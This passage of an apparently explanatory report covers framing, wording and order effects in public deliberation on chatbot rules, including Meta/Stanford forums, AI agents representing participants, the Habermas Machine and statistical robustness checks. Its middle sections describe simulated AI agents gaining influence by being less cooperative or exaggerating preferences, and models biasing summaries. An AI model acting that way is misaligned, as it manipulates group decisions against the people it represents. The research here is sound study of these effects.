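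- homogenization, the fall in the standard deviation of the group's opinions;
- polarization, the movement of the group's average toward whichever extreme was nearer at the start;
- domination, the movement of the average toward the initial views of the group's men, or of its better-educated or richer members.

For example, suppose a group's average support for the dose rule rises from 0.60 to 0.65, while the standard deviation falls from 0.30 to 0.25. Homogenization and polarization are both 0.05. If the men's average started at 0.50, domination by men is −0.05, because the group's average moved away from that starting point.

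Luskin and colleagues found no routine or strong tendency for groups to become more alike, move toward extremes, or move toward the views of advantaged members. On average, groups became very slightly more alike and, if anything, moved a little toward the middle and away from advantaged members' views. This is reassuring about deliberative polls, but it is an average across thousands of cases, and particular groups may still have had these problems. Fishkin, who developed the format, co-wrote the study.

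The finding may not extend to groups that have to agree on a text. Participants in a deliberative poll fill in questionnaires individually. Luskin and colleagues note that making a collective decision may change the effects of discussion, and a panel that drafts rules for a chatbot has to make many such decisions.

Under these measures, a framing distortion that affects every group equally can also look like healthy moderation. Suppose a one-sided briefing moves every group's average support for a rule from 0.45 to 0.55. Support has gone from a minority to a majority, but the formula gives negative polarization because each group started below the midpoint and moved away from the nearer extreme. If opinions within each group stay as spread out as before, homogenization is zero.

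A measure proposed by Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) could help a little. They use Kendall's τ to examine whether deliberation reshuffles who agrees with whom or moves everyone in parallel. This statistic compares the order of people's opinions before and after deliberation, and equals 1 when the order is unchanged. If four people rate the dose rule 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10 and later rate it 3, 5, 7 and 9, the average has risen by a point and τ is 1. A shared slant might produce a parallel shift like this, but so might a good argument that everyone found equally convincing. A low τ is ambiguous too, since random answers also reshuffle people.

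### One briefing for everyone

Barisione (2012), in *Framing a Deliberation*, argues that organizers frame a deliberation before anyone speaks, by deciding what the issue is about, which options are available and which aspects deserve attention. Those decisions in turn suggest what caused the problem, who is responsible and what kind of remedy would make sense. This can happen even if the briefing contains no explicit judgments and lists arguments on every side.

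A briefing can include counterarguments without including a counterframe. Suppose a briefing called "Preventing harm from medical chatbots" gives the argument that refusing dose questions would prevent some overdoses, and the counterargument that a clear warning might prevent just as many. The two arguments are balanced, but both treat the issue as one of safety. A counterframe would present the issue as how people without a doctor can get reliable information, and would count a refusal as a possible harm in itself. Participants could weigh the briefing's arguments carefully and never consider the issue this way.

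Barisione recommends giving participants competing frames as well as competing arguments, and letting them redefine the issue as they deliberate. This fits Druckman and Nelson's finding that conversation removed framing effects only when it included conflicting perspectives. Barisione's approach is harder to carry out, because every frame needs an advocate and somebody still has to decide which frames to include.

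Organizers have outside advisers with different views check the briefing for balance. Participants also choose questions for panels of competing experts, so a group that notices a missing perspective can ask about it. Both safeguards probably catch obvious bias, but more than one briefing can be fair. Two briefings on the dose rule, one beginning with overdoses and the other with rural patients, could both satisfy the same advisers and still produce different votes.

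Organizers can vary the materials, as Kadlec, Sprain and Carcasson (2012) did in *Framing for Democracy*. They ran eight forums with 76 students, four using an issue guide framed for debate and four using one framed for deliberation. The same moderator led every forum and kept to a limited role. With so few forums, and students whose experience of deliberation ranged from minimal to deep, the study could detect only large effects on opinion.

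Farrar and colleagues explain why such experiments don't appeal to organizers. Giving some participants a different kind of deliberation leaves fewer to represent the public's considered opinion, and some participants get a version that is less than the best. Changing only the order of the two issues avoids this, because everyone eventually discusses both. The objection has force when one version is clearly worse, but it is much weaker when organizers have two good briefings and no reason to prefer either. In that case, they would also want to know whether the choice affects the results.

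### What Meta's forum on chatbots found

In October 2023, Meta worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team on a deliberative poll about how chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part over a weekend, and a control group of 1,108 only answered the surveys. The polling company had first interviewed more than 16,000 people, so fewer than one in ten joined the discussions.

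Participants discussed how humanlike chatbots should be, whether they may say offensive things, and what they may do with personal data. These questions are much closer to what an AI constitution covers than airports or immigration are, although the forum produced ratings of proposals, not a written document. For each country, the table shows how many of 36 ratings changed significantly more or less than the control group's, and the largest such change on a 0–10 scale.

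| Country | Participants | Control group | Significant changes | Largest change | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 336 | 362 | 7 | −1.15 | Use past conversations even if the user is not informed |
| Germany | 402 | 236 | 8 | +1.01 | Rely mainly on sources from the user's national organizations |
| Spain | 414 | 272 | 11 | +0.99 | Use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them |
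| United States | 393 | 238 | 4 | −0.60 | Use past conversations even if the user is not informed |

That makes 30 significant changes in 144 comparisons, when about 7 would be expected by chance. In 122 of the 144, the participants' average moved by less than half a point relative to the control group. The largest change was 11% of the scale, smaller than the 17% overall shift on revenue sharing in New Haven, though the two scales are only roughly comparable. People's views on new questions about AI therefore do not always change dramatically, but around 60% of these participants had already used a chatbot, so the subject was not entirely new to them.

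Familiarity with chatbots seems to have mattered within countries. In Brazil, chatbot users and non-users ended up further apart on whether chatbots may give offensive replies, largely because non-users withdrew their support. In the United States, the two groups moved toward each other.

Chang and colleagues also consider the unchanged opinions important, because participants kept them after seeing counterarguments. This is reasonable, but participants saw only the arguments in one set of materials, and some real changes probably went undetected. In the United States, a change of 0.44 relative to the control group was too small to be statistically significant.

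Several apparent effects of deliberation look weaker when compared with the control group. German participants lowered their rating of making chatbots as humanlike as possible without informing the user by 0.69 points, but the control group lowered its rating by 0.50 without deliberating. Some of the German comparisons are also unreliable, because the two groups already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the deliberation. On national sources, the proposal with the largest German change, participants started 0.70 points below the control group. Part of the 1.01-point change may therefore come from both groups moving from unusual starting ratings back toward more typical ones.

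### Which rules would have changed

For 26 of the questions, Chang and colleagues also give the shares of people for, against, in the middle and unsure. Unlike average ratings, these shares show which proposals an organizer following majority rule would have adopted. In the United States, the organizer would have adopted four more proposals after deliberation than before, and dropped none. For example, support for preventing a chatbot with an entertaining personality from answering questions outside that role rose from 43% to 58%. Part of the reason is that fewer people answered "don't know".

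If an organizer had instead adopted every proposal with more supporters than opponents, deliberation would have added none and removed two. One was the use of past conversations without informing the user, for which support fell from 44% to 34% and opposition rose from 36% to 52%. The other would have let chatbots designed as assistants be offensive. Whether deliberation lengthened or shortened the American list therefore depends on the adoption rule. The two rules give flip rates of 15% and 8%, and no proposal flips under both.

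Only one of these six flips, on the use of past conversations, came with a change in average rating that differed significantly from the control group's. Participants' support for humanlike chatbots whose users are informed rose just enough to become a majority, but the control group's average rating rose more than theirs. Without a control group, an organizer would have credited deliberation with a rise in support that might have happened anyway.

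Conditions in the wording affected support much more than the weekend of discussion did. After deliberation, 34% of Americans supported using past conversations if the user was not informed, and 75% if the user was. These are different policies, so people should answer them differently. The case is less clear for a proposal that chatbots should use data such as a user's online activity to personalize replies. It drew 43% support when it did not mention permission and 71% when it did. The gap grew from 21 points before deliberation to 27 after. Discussion did not lead people to assume that the shorter version required permission, perhaps because seeing the two together made the shorter one look like a proposal to act without it. An organizer who asked only the shorter question could not have known how many opponents objected only to the lack of permission.

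Some of the wording also favored the proposals. All three proposals on past conversations said that the purpose was to offer "the best user experience", and none mentioned that the company might benefit from longer conversations. YouGov's experiment on the human rights convention showed how much a reason inside a statement can add to its support. Here, participants turned against the proposal on uninformed users despite the favorable reason, which suggests that the phrase did not determine the outcome. It may still have raised support for the other two. Chang and colleagues describe a common agenda with one set of pros and cons, vetted by an advisory committee, and report no comparison with another briefing or wording.

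### Later forums, including one on AI agents

Meta and Stanford have repeated the format. The Stanford Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes a forum with around 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and a control group of about 1,000. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reported on a forum of 319 Americans on AI wearables, again with a control group that only answered the surveys.

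The first forum to involve several companies took place in November 2025 and dealt with AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks for their users. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part, and 503 people from the United States and India deliberated. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, academics and nonprofits, including CIP, vetted the briefing for balance and accuracy. Involving several companies should make it harder for any one to tilt the agenda toward its own product, but it offers less protection against assumptions they share, such as that people will want agents to do more for them over time.

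Participants favored agents for repetitive, low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that they were more open to letting agents act independently with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an action became final. They also wanted agents to ask about cultural preferences instead of inferring them from a user's location or language. Neither summary gives the size of any opinion change, a comparison with a control group, or results from a second version of the materials. The finding on safeguards resembles the 2023 results on permission, and a rule about medical agents would probably pass or fail depending on whether the proposal mentioned user approval.

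An existing law can also set the agenda for a deliberation. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberative poll on AI regulation, which had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, as well as control groups. Participants discussed the proposals in Colorado's Consumer AI Act, which covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people. The organizers therefore did not have to invent the options, but all participants started from the legislators' view of the problem.

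## When AI models represent participants or interpret their answers

Deliberation takes time and money, and the largest AI forum described above had about 1,500 participants. Researchers and companies have used language models to do some of the work in three ways. A model can interview someone and then represent that person in a discussion, draft a statement that a whole group might accept, or help convert people's answers into rules, as OpenAI's models did in 2025. In each case, the result may depend on how both people and the model respond to wording and order. Only the evidence on the third use comes from an actual rule-writing process.

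### Agents that speak for people

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents already deliberate on behalf of users. The most detailed test of such agents appears in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026), which reports experiments at Google DeepMind. The researchers used a language model to invent 368 Americans, called personas, each with a life story. An agent interviewed a persona about a topic such as privacy or deepfakes, then joined four other agents in a text discussion. Each agent sent one message per round, and then another model, the Policy Writer, revised a draft policy.

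At first, the agents drafted rules for swarms of AI agents, and in all 1,000 deliberations they agreed as soon as the discussion was allowed to end. Personas found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90% of the time, and in the policy of a group that had never heard from them 69% of the time. Of the 1,000 policies, 916 required human approval for certain actions. A process that writes much the same rules for every group will look robust to changes in wording, whatever people want.

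To create real disagreement, the researchers had the agents divide a budget among four priorities instead. They measured a persona's influence by how similar the final budget was to the one the persona had wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × Σ |*pᵢ* − *gᵢ*|,

where *pᵢ* and *gᵢ* are the percentages that the persona and the group gave to priority *i*. If a persona wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 each, the similarity is 80.

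The main experiment covered 5,947 deliberations, excluding 53 in which models refused to discuss biological research. Agents had more influence when they spoke later, wrote more, cooperated less or stated preferences in numbers. Instructions to argue more analytically made no significant difference. The five agents in each discussion ran on models from five developers. Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least, with no significant differences among the other three.

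Anthis and colleagues show these effects in a chart. They give exact sizes for a second experiment, with 6,000 deliberations among five Gemini models, in which the same factors mattered.

| Change to one agent | Gain in similarity (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten more words per message | 0.36 |
| One step less cooperative on a ten-point scale | 0.34 |
| Speaking one place later, out of five | 0.44 |
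| Stating preferences in numbers | 2.45 |
| Stating exaggerated preferences in numbers | 2.12 |
| Using the most influential Gemini model, not the least | 1.28 |

These gains were small, as was the gain from having an agent at all. The final budget was 75.0% similar to what a persona wanted when it had an agent in the group and 68.8% similar when it did not, a difference of 6.2 points. Increasing the instructed message length from about 5 words to 100 works out to a gain of 3.4 points. Going from most to least cooperative added 3.1 points, and speaking last instead of first added about 1.8. So a participant whose agent wrote very little could lose more than half the benefit of being represented.

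Even if an organizer gives every agent the same model and word limit, the last speaker probably has an advantage, because it can reply to everyone else just before the Policy Writer revises the draft. In the main experiment, agents had less influence with exaggerated numbers than with accurate ones. Among the Gemini models, exaggeration made no significant difference.

The experiment shows who gets their way, but not how much the group's decision changes. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that changes in collective outcomes are hard to identify with such a simple task. The task also gives no flip rate, because it involves dividing a budget rather than adopting or rejecting rules.

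### What 746 people thought of the process

In a preregistered study, 746 Americans tried three processes in random order, each on a randomly chosen topic. In one, they discussed the budget themselves with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and then took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the policy alone, using that interview and mock interviews with four personas.

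Participants compared the three on a scale from 1 to 10, giving averages of 7.6 to taking part directly, 6.9 to having an agent and 6.1 to the single model. They also rated both discussions above the single model on a questionnaire about procedural fairness, but the difference between the two discussions was not statistically significant.

Anthis and colleagues conclude that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap and 82% of the fairness gap between the single model and direct participation. The satisfaction figure depends on the questionnaire. The 68% matches the published effect sizes for a standard satisfaction scale (0.26 out of 0.38), but the direct comparison gives about 58% and ratings during the discussions give 40%. Direct participation also meant talking to AI agents, so the study did not compare agents with a human assembly. When asked to imagine that comparison, participants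 split evenly.

None of this measures robustness, because each participant saw only one discussion per process and could not know whether the budget would have been different if their agent had spoken first. People can reasonably find a process fair even if its result depends on the speaking order, particularly if the order is random. They may also like features that make influence unequal. Participants with less cooperative agents more strongly preferred agents to direct discussion, and less cooperative agents were the ones that gained influence in the simulations. Yet 80% of participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

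### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is the best-known system for drafting group statements. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the UK on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. People in small groups, usually of five, each write a private opinion. One model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses these predictions to run a simulated election. Participants then rank the leading statements and criticize the winner, and the machine drafts a revision.

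Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were fellow participants with some training and a cash incentive, not professionals.

Several tests show that the statement depends on how the process is designed. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement of the statements. The number of rounds also matters. People in the minority made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement. After the critiques, that weight rose to 0.36. An organizer who stopped after one round would therefore publish a statement closer to the majority's view.

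Changing the model that predicts participants' rankings can change which statement wins the simulated election, even if nobody's opinion has changed. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that they had not trained for the task, predicted rankings less accurately than their small specialized model. They did not measure how often this difference would change the winning statement. Current models may predict rankings better.

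The machine does respond to what people write. In tests of its predecessor, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) found that participants whose opinions the researchers had left out agreed less with the resulting statement, by 0.47 points on a rating scale. The machine can also add ideas that no participant suggested. *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes a group that discussed compulsory voting and got a winning statement with such an addition, a proposal that the government invest in other ways to raise turnout. An addition like this to a written rule would need a vote.

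If the machine favored one side of an issue, it could push every group in the same direction. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39% to 51% after deliberation. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested whether groups moved toward positions that the machine's statements overly supported, and found no significant relationship across the assembly's nine questions. The estimate was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, so the data are compatible with no effect or with an effect twice the estimate.

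None of these tests measured the effect of giving a model the same opinions in a different order, but research on summaries suggests that order could matter. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) notes that models often give too much weight to the first documents they receive, whereas late speakers had the advantage in the DeepMind study. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that the effect of speaking order on a summary of a debate depended on how the model produced the summary. One attempt to correct the bias through the prompt had no significant effect.

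When models draft summaries for larger groups, they can also underrepresent minority positions. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found this tendency in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, which collected 3,000 opinions on ten questions and tested 18 models as summarizers. Checking for this with another general-purpose model may not help much, since the correlation between such models' ratings of summaries and people's ratings never exceeded 0.4.

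### The model that interpreted OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's conclusions depended on a model at several points. The Model Spec Ranker, which ranked replies according to the Spec, used GPT-5 Thinking, so the finding of about 80% agreement was between participants and that model's reading of the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking also graded how relevant each conversation was to each section of the Spec, and only conversations with the top grade counted toward that section's agreement score. A different model could therefore have changed both the rankings and which conversations counted toward the results for a topic such as political content.

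Suppose the Spec said that a chatbot should "provide health information without replacing a professional". One model might interpret this as allowing answers about medication doses, and another as requiring a refusal. If most participants rank an answer with the dose first, they agree with the first model, and nobody proposes a change. If the second model is used instead, the same rankings show disagreement and become evidence for rewriting the rule. The automated method would then select the edit that most improved agreement between the participants' rankings and the second model's, but that edit may do little under the first model's interpretation.

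OpenAI acknowledges that its results can change with the base model. The comparisons described earlier varied only how the company found its proposals. OpenAI left it to future research to test other base models and to examine whether some interpretations favor particular perspectives.

The company's reviewers knew what each passage was supposed to mean, but they could not supply the hundreds of thousands of rankings the automated method needed. Using a model was the practical choice, though it did not necessarily have to be this model.

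### How sensitive models are to framing

*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models changed their choice between two options when the description changed but the facts did not. The scenarios involved moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicts between social roles. The study also tested ordinary paraphrases to show how often decisions change without deliberate framing. The table gives the share of decisions that changed, with the paraphrase figure in brackets.

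| Change in the description | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasizes different values | 40% (18%) | 36% (21%) | 47% (22%) |
| Emphasizes short- or long-term effects | 30% (23%) | 23% (16%) | 38% (20%) |
| Uses more vivid language | 17% (19%) | 9% (11%) | 14% (14%) |

The headline figure of 28.6% matches Llama's overall rate, and the other two models' rates were 21.9% and 32.3%. Much of this is ordinary instability, and vivid language changed decisions no more often than a paraphrase did. Emphasizing different values had a large additional effect, but some of those versions would fail the opening section's test for a reasonable rewording. One changes "a post with harmful ideology" to "a contested idea raising an open debate", which someone who considers the post harmful would not accept. The researchers also chose framings to push each model away from its original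 decision, so the rates do not show how often a typical change of wording would change a decision.

Telling the models to be objective made their decisions change more often, in 51% to 53% of cases, which is about as often as if they had chosen at random. A method that altered the models' internal calculations reduced the overall rates to between 13% and 21%.

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) used questions with correct answers in law, medicine and finance. On multiple-choice questions, nine open models were right 55% to 62% of the time with neutral wording, and 70% to 90% when the question named the correct answer. On yes/no questions, the models were right 52% to 61% of the time, and none answered every version of any case correctly. Each case had about 63 versions, so even a model with a 95% chance of being right on each would get all 63 right only 4% of the time, if its errors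 were independent.

Most models were also more accurate when the correct answer was "yes", which resembles acquiescence in people. Larger models were more consistent under misleading wording. Both studies' main tests used models much less capable than today's best, so the percentages may not apply to a system an AI company would use now. But Hwang and colleagues found similar patterns in additional tests on larger and closed models.

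### When a model's errors add to people's

When a framing shifts both participants' answers and a model's answers in the same direction, the effects add up. In the opening section's invented example, support for answering dose questions was 70% under a favorable description and 55% under an unfavorable one. Suppose AI agents then vote on these people's behalf after reading the same description, and the favorable version changes one in ten "no" votes to "yes", while the unfavorable version changes one in ten "yes" votes to "no". Support becomes 73% and 49.5%, so the gap grows from 15 points to 23.5 and the unfavorable version no longer produces a majority.

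If the agents see only people's answers and copy them accurately, the gap stays at 15 points. If they reverse one vote in ten at random, support becomes 66% and 54%. The gap narrows to 12 points, but only because random errors pull both results toward 50%. Guesses by people without an opinion have much the same effect.

Recruiting more participants reduces the effect of errors that differ from agent to agent, but not the effect of a bias that all the agents share. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) found that two agents in discussion typically moved toward a particular opinion on each topic, often the one the model gave when nobody had assigned it a view. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) measured biases that models introduced when improving people's social media posts. Using several models could reduce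 such a bias, but the DeepMind results suggest that it would also give some participants more influential agents than others have.

An AI agent that conducts interviews may word its questions differently for each person. This could average out the effect of any one wording, but it could also hide a consistent slant, since critics would have no single questionnaire to examine.

### What simulated participants can test

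Simulations are good for finding faults in how a process works. Organizers can run the same discussion thousands of times while changing only the speaking order, the model or the word limit, which would be unaffordable with people. In *Rules Before Oracles*, Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026) ran about 17,000 simulated polls to compare rules for choosing which arguments voters see. They measured the share of the available reasons that each voter's list covered. When a coordinated group flooded the poll with similar arguments, coverage fell from 0.81 to 0.34 under one rule and to 0.44 under another that adjusted for the number of authors. An organizer could use this result to decide which rule to try first.

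The results cannot show how people would respond to a reworded question, because the simulated answers come from models that react to wording in their own ways. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), an early GPT model gave nearly uniform answers to some survey questions, and a third of those answers changed when the options appeared in reverse order. One order effect was much larger than is typical in people. Simulated groups may also agree too easily, as the DeepMind agents did when they drafted rules. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared models with human groups that had started from the same answers, and found that the model groups overstated consensus. Anthis and colleagues did not intend their personas to forecast human behavior accurately.

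Models represent people more accurately when they have data from those people. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) trained models on Brazilian volunteers' choices between pairs of policies from the 2022 presidential election. The models predicted the volunteers' other choices better than a rule that assumed each volunteer always sided with their preferred candidate. However, those other choices came from the same survey, in the same format, so the result doesn't show how well the models would predict answers to a reworded question. Checking that would require asking people the reworded question.

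## Which robustness checks to run and report

Simulated participants cannot show how people would answer a reworded question, so an organizer has to ask people. The checks below are in the order an organizer would use them. Most come from survey research, and none of the organizers described so far reported running them as a set. The sample sizes are calculations, and the example results are invented.

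### Before anyone votes

For each rule that people might dispute, the organizer prepares at least two wordings, which people on both sides should approve. For the dose rule, someone who wants the chatbot to answer and someone who wants it to refuse could each have a veto. If they approve more wordings than the process can use, the organizer can choose among them at random. The organizer then shows each wording to a random half of the participants. A difference in agreement between the halves reveals a framing effect.

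The organizer then preregisters the plan, which means publishing it before collecting votes. The plan should give the wordings, the cutoff, the treatment of passes and the main scoring method, so that nobody can try several options and keep the one with the most convenient result. Preregistration is rare in research on public attitudes to AI. Of the 44 papers that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed, one mentioned preregistration and two included everything needed to repeat the study.

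They also warn that stressing preregistration can lead people to undervalue exploratory research. The concern is fair for a platform where participants write the statements, because nobody can preregister a statement that doesn't exist yet. But the organizer can preregister a procedure, such as giving every new statement within three points of the cutoff a second wording and another vote.

A pretest catches wordings that people misunderstand. Pew Research Center calls pretesting essential, especially for new questions, and many questions about chatbots are new. *Best Practices for Survey Research*, a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), recommends interviewing people similar to the eventual participants about how they interpreted each question and reached their answer. A dozen interviews can reveal a misreading but are too few to show how common it is.

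If participants can add statements, the organizer may also want to know whether the seed statements shaped the result. Testing this takes several separate panels for each of two seed sets. Early statements influence later ones within a panel, so 500 people in one panel amount to a single observation of what those seeds produce. With three panels per seed set, there are only 20 ways to divide the six panels into two equal sets, so even the most extreme result would have a two-sided probability of 2 in 20, or 10%, if the seeds made no difference. With four panels per set, there are 70 divisions, and the probability falls to 3%. A test at the conventional 5% level therefore needs at least eight panels, which would leave only 125 people in each if there were 1,000 participants.

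The panels will produce different statements, so someone also has to judge which rules match. At least two people should do this independently, without knowing which seeds each panel saw, and the organizer should report how often they agreed.

### While people answer

Some of the rules should also appear in reversed form, such as "the chatbot should not answer dose questions", with each version shown to a random half of the participants. Comparing the two halves' answers detects acquiescence or misreading, and a few such pairs can show how common these problems are in the whole sample.

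Randomizing the order of questions and options keeps any one order from favoring a rule, and comparing the orders shows how large the effect is. The order of words inside a question can matter too. *Effects of Stem and Response Order on Response Patterns in Satisfaction Ratings* found that answers to four of eight questions changed depending on whether "satisfied" or "dissatisfied" came first in the question. An organizer could therefore ask some respondents whether a chatbot "should or should not" do something and others whether it "should not or should." AAPOR often prefers general questions before specific ones on the same subject, so an organizer might randomize the order of subjects but keep the general questions first within each.

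On Polis, the software chooses the order in which participants see statements. Gelauff recommends that platforms record what each participant saw and the probability that it would be shown. Without that record, an organizer cannot reliably test for an order effect afterward.

A "no opinion" option lets people without a view avoid guessing. AAPOR adds that forcing people to answer makes them more likely to abandon the survey. The organizer should report agreement both with and without the "no opinion" answers, since including them can change whether a rule passes.

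Asking the same person a question twice can reveal unstable answers. Ghafouri and colleagues propose measuring the share of people who answer the same way both times, and treat 50% as the level expected by chance for a yes/no question. The chance level is much higher for a popular rule. If everyone answered at random with an 85% chance of agreeing with the rule, their two answers would match 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time. For a rule with 85% agreement, 75% consistency would therefore be almost no evidence of stable individual opinions.

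Their formulas can also score questions instead of people. This suits rule-writing better because the organizer can revise an unstable question without discarding participants.

### How many people a split test needs

The number of people needed for each wording is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *p* is the share who agree and *d* is the wording effect. The number 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

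| Wording effect | People per version at 70% agreement | People per version at 85% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 330 | 200 |
| 5 points | 1,320 | 800 |
| 2 points | 8,240 | 5,000 |

Detecting a two-point shift on a single statement with 85% agreement, which is close to the 2023 cutoff, would take about 10,000 people, ten times as many as took part.

Each statement in 2023 received roughly 139 votes. Splitting them between two wordings would leave about 70 each, enough to detect only differences of about 22 percentage points at 70% agreement. The median consultation that Gelauff analyzed had a median of 79 votes per statement, so the same split would detect only differences of about 29 points. Finding no effect with so few votes would be very weak evidence that wording doesn't matter.

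Pooling the statements makes it possible to detect much smaller effects. Suppose the 2023 organizers had written a second version of each of the 275 statements, for example by replacing "AI" with "chatbot", and chosen a version at random each time a statement appeared. Across all statements, each wording would have received about 19,000 votes, enough to detect an average effect of 1.3 points.

Choosing the version separately for every statement matters because each participant then sees a mixture, so people who agree with most things raise agreement with both versions about equally. If each person saw only one version, and any two votes by the same person had a correlation of 0.05, the smallest detectable average effect would rise to about 2.2 points. A change to the opening instructions has to be tested with one version per person, since a participant can read only one set.

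Effects in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. If the new wording raised agreement with half of the statements by five points and lowered it with the other half by five, the average effect would be zero, but the differences between versions would still vary more than expected by chance. With 70 votes per version, the standard deviation of these differences would be 7.8 points by chance alone and 9.2 points with the effects. That gap is easy to detect across 275 statements.

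Identifying the affected statements is harder. Testing each of the 275 statements separately at the 5% level would produce about 14 false positives even if wording never mattered. The largest observed gaps are also mostly due to chance. If true effects have a standard deviation of five points around zero, the best estimate of the true effect behind an observed 15-point gap is only about 4 points.

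The organizer can detect smaller wording effects by holding a second vote on the statements nearest the cutoff. If the 1,002 participants in 2023 had each cast their 38 votes on the same 38 statements, each of a statement's two wordings would have received about 500 votes. At 85% agreement, the smallest detectable effect would have fallen from 17 percentage points to about 6.

Asking the same people both versions requires even fewer participants. If one person in five answers the two versions differently, 620 people are enough to detect a five-point effect at 70% agreement, compared with 2,640 if each person answers only one version. But participants who recognize the question may repeat their first answer to seem consistent, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

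### After the votes are in

In a multiverse analysis, the organizer repeats the analysis under every combination of reasonable choices and reports how often each rule is adopted. This shows which rules depend more on the method than on the votes.

For the 2023 votes, the choices could include

- whose votes to count, since the published totals disagree;
- whether passes count against a statement;
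- whether to divide participants into two, three or four groups;
- whether to rank statements by GAC, by their lowest approval in any group, or by overall agreement;
- whether to stop at 95 ideas or 58 principles, the two ways of matching Anthropic's constitution.

Overall agreement ignores the groups, so these choices give 56 distinct analyses. Suppose the dose rule is adopted in 28 of them, exactly those that leave out passes. Whether it is adopted then depends only on how the organizer treats passes, and the next step is to find out why people passed.

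If a rule is adopted in half the analyses, that does not mean it has a 50% chance of being right. Someone could raise or lower that share by adding nearly identical analyses, so the list of analysis choices belongs in the preregistered plan.

The robustness checks should also cover how Polis groups people. Grossi notes that principal component analysis, which Polis uses to map participants, was not designed for binary votes. The grouping method can also put people in a group whose center is far from their position. Other methods try to treat individuals more fairly, and rerunning the analysis with one of them would show whether the rules depend on this choice.

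Some differences between analyses are mistakes. According to Gelauff, when Polis groups participants, it ignores statements that moderators rejected, but its exports still contain the votes on them. Polis also stores "agree" as −1 in its database and reverses the sign when it exports the data. An analyst who misses either point will get different results, so these errors need correcting before the multiverse analysis begins. Gelauff could not reproduce Polis's reported groups from the exported votes, which is a reason to keep the published grouping as one of the options.

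The results are more informative if the organizer separates popular rules from divisive ones. Nearly any method will adopt a rule that almost everyone supports, so a long list of such rules can make the process look robust. When Hafid and colleagues compared selection methods, they similarly reported two controversial questions about protest separately from four consensual ones.

Finally, the organizer should ask participants whether they approve of the finished text, because none of the earlier checks can detect a mistake made while merging statements or turning them into instructions for a model. Such a mistake may have happened with the "least scary" principle in 2023. Participants should see each final rule together with a few replies from a model that follows it. With 400 participants, the organizer can measure 85% approval to within about 3.5 points.

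### What to report

The table shows results for an invented process that adopts every rule with at least 70% agreement. Three separate samples of 1,320 people took part. The first saw the original wording, the second saw it again as a repeat, and the third saw an alternative wording. The 95% interval around each figure extends about 1.5 to 3 points on either side.

| The chatbot should... | Original | Original, new sample | Alternative | Label |
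|---|---|---|---|---|
| say it is an AI when asked | 91% | 92% | 90% | Stable |
| cite sources for facts | 88% | 87% | 86% | Stable |
| admit when it is unsure | 84% | 85% | 81% | Stable |
| ask before sharing personal data | 82% | 81% | 83% | Stable |
| suggest human help in a crisis | 79% | 80% | 77% | Stable |
| answer dose questions | 76% | 75% | 62% | Sensitive |
| refuse to write insults | 71% | 69% | 72% | Undecided |
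| give both sides on political questions | 68% | 69% | 74% | Undecided |
| keep replies short | 55% | 56% | 53% | Stable |
| remember earlier conversations | 48% | 47% | 58% | Stable |
| **Rules adopted** | 7 | 6 | 7 | |
| **Flip rate against original** | | 10% | 20% | |
| **Overlap with original set** | | 86% | 75% | |

A rule is stable if its whole interval is on the same side of the cutoff in every version, and sensitive if the whole interval is above the cutoff in one version and below it in another. Any other rule is undecided. Overlap is the number of rules in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

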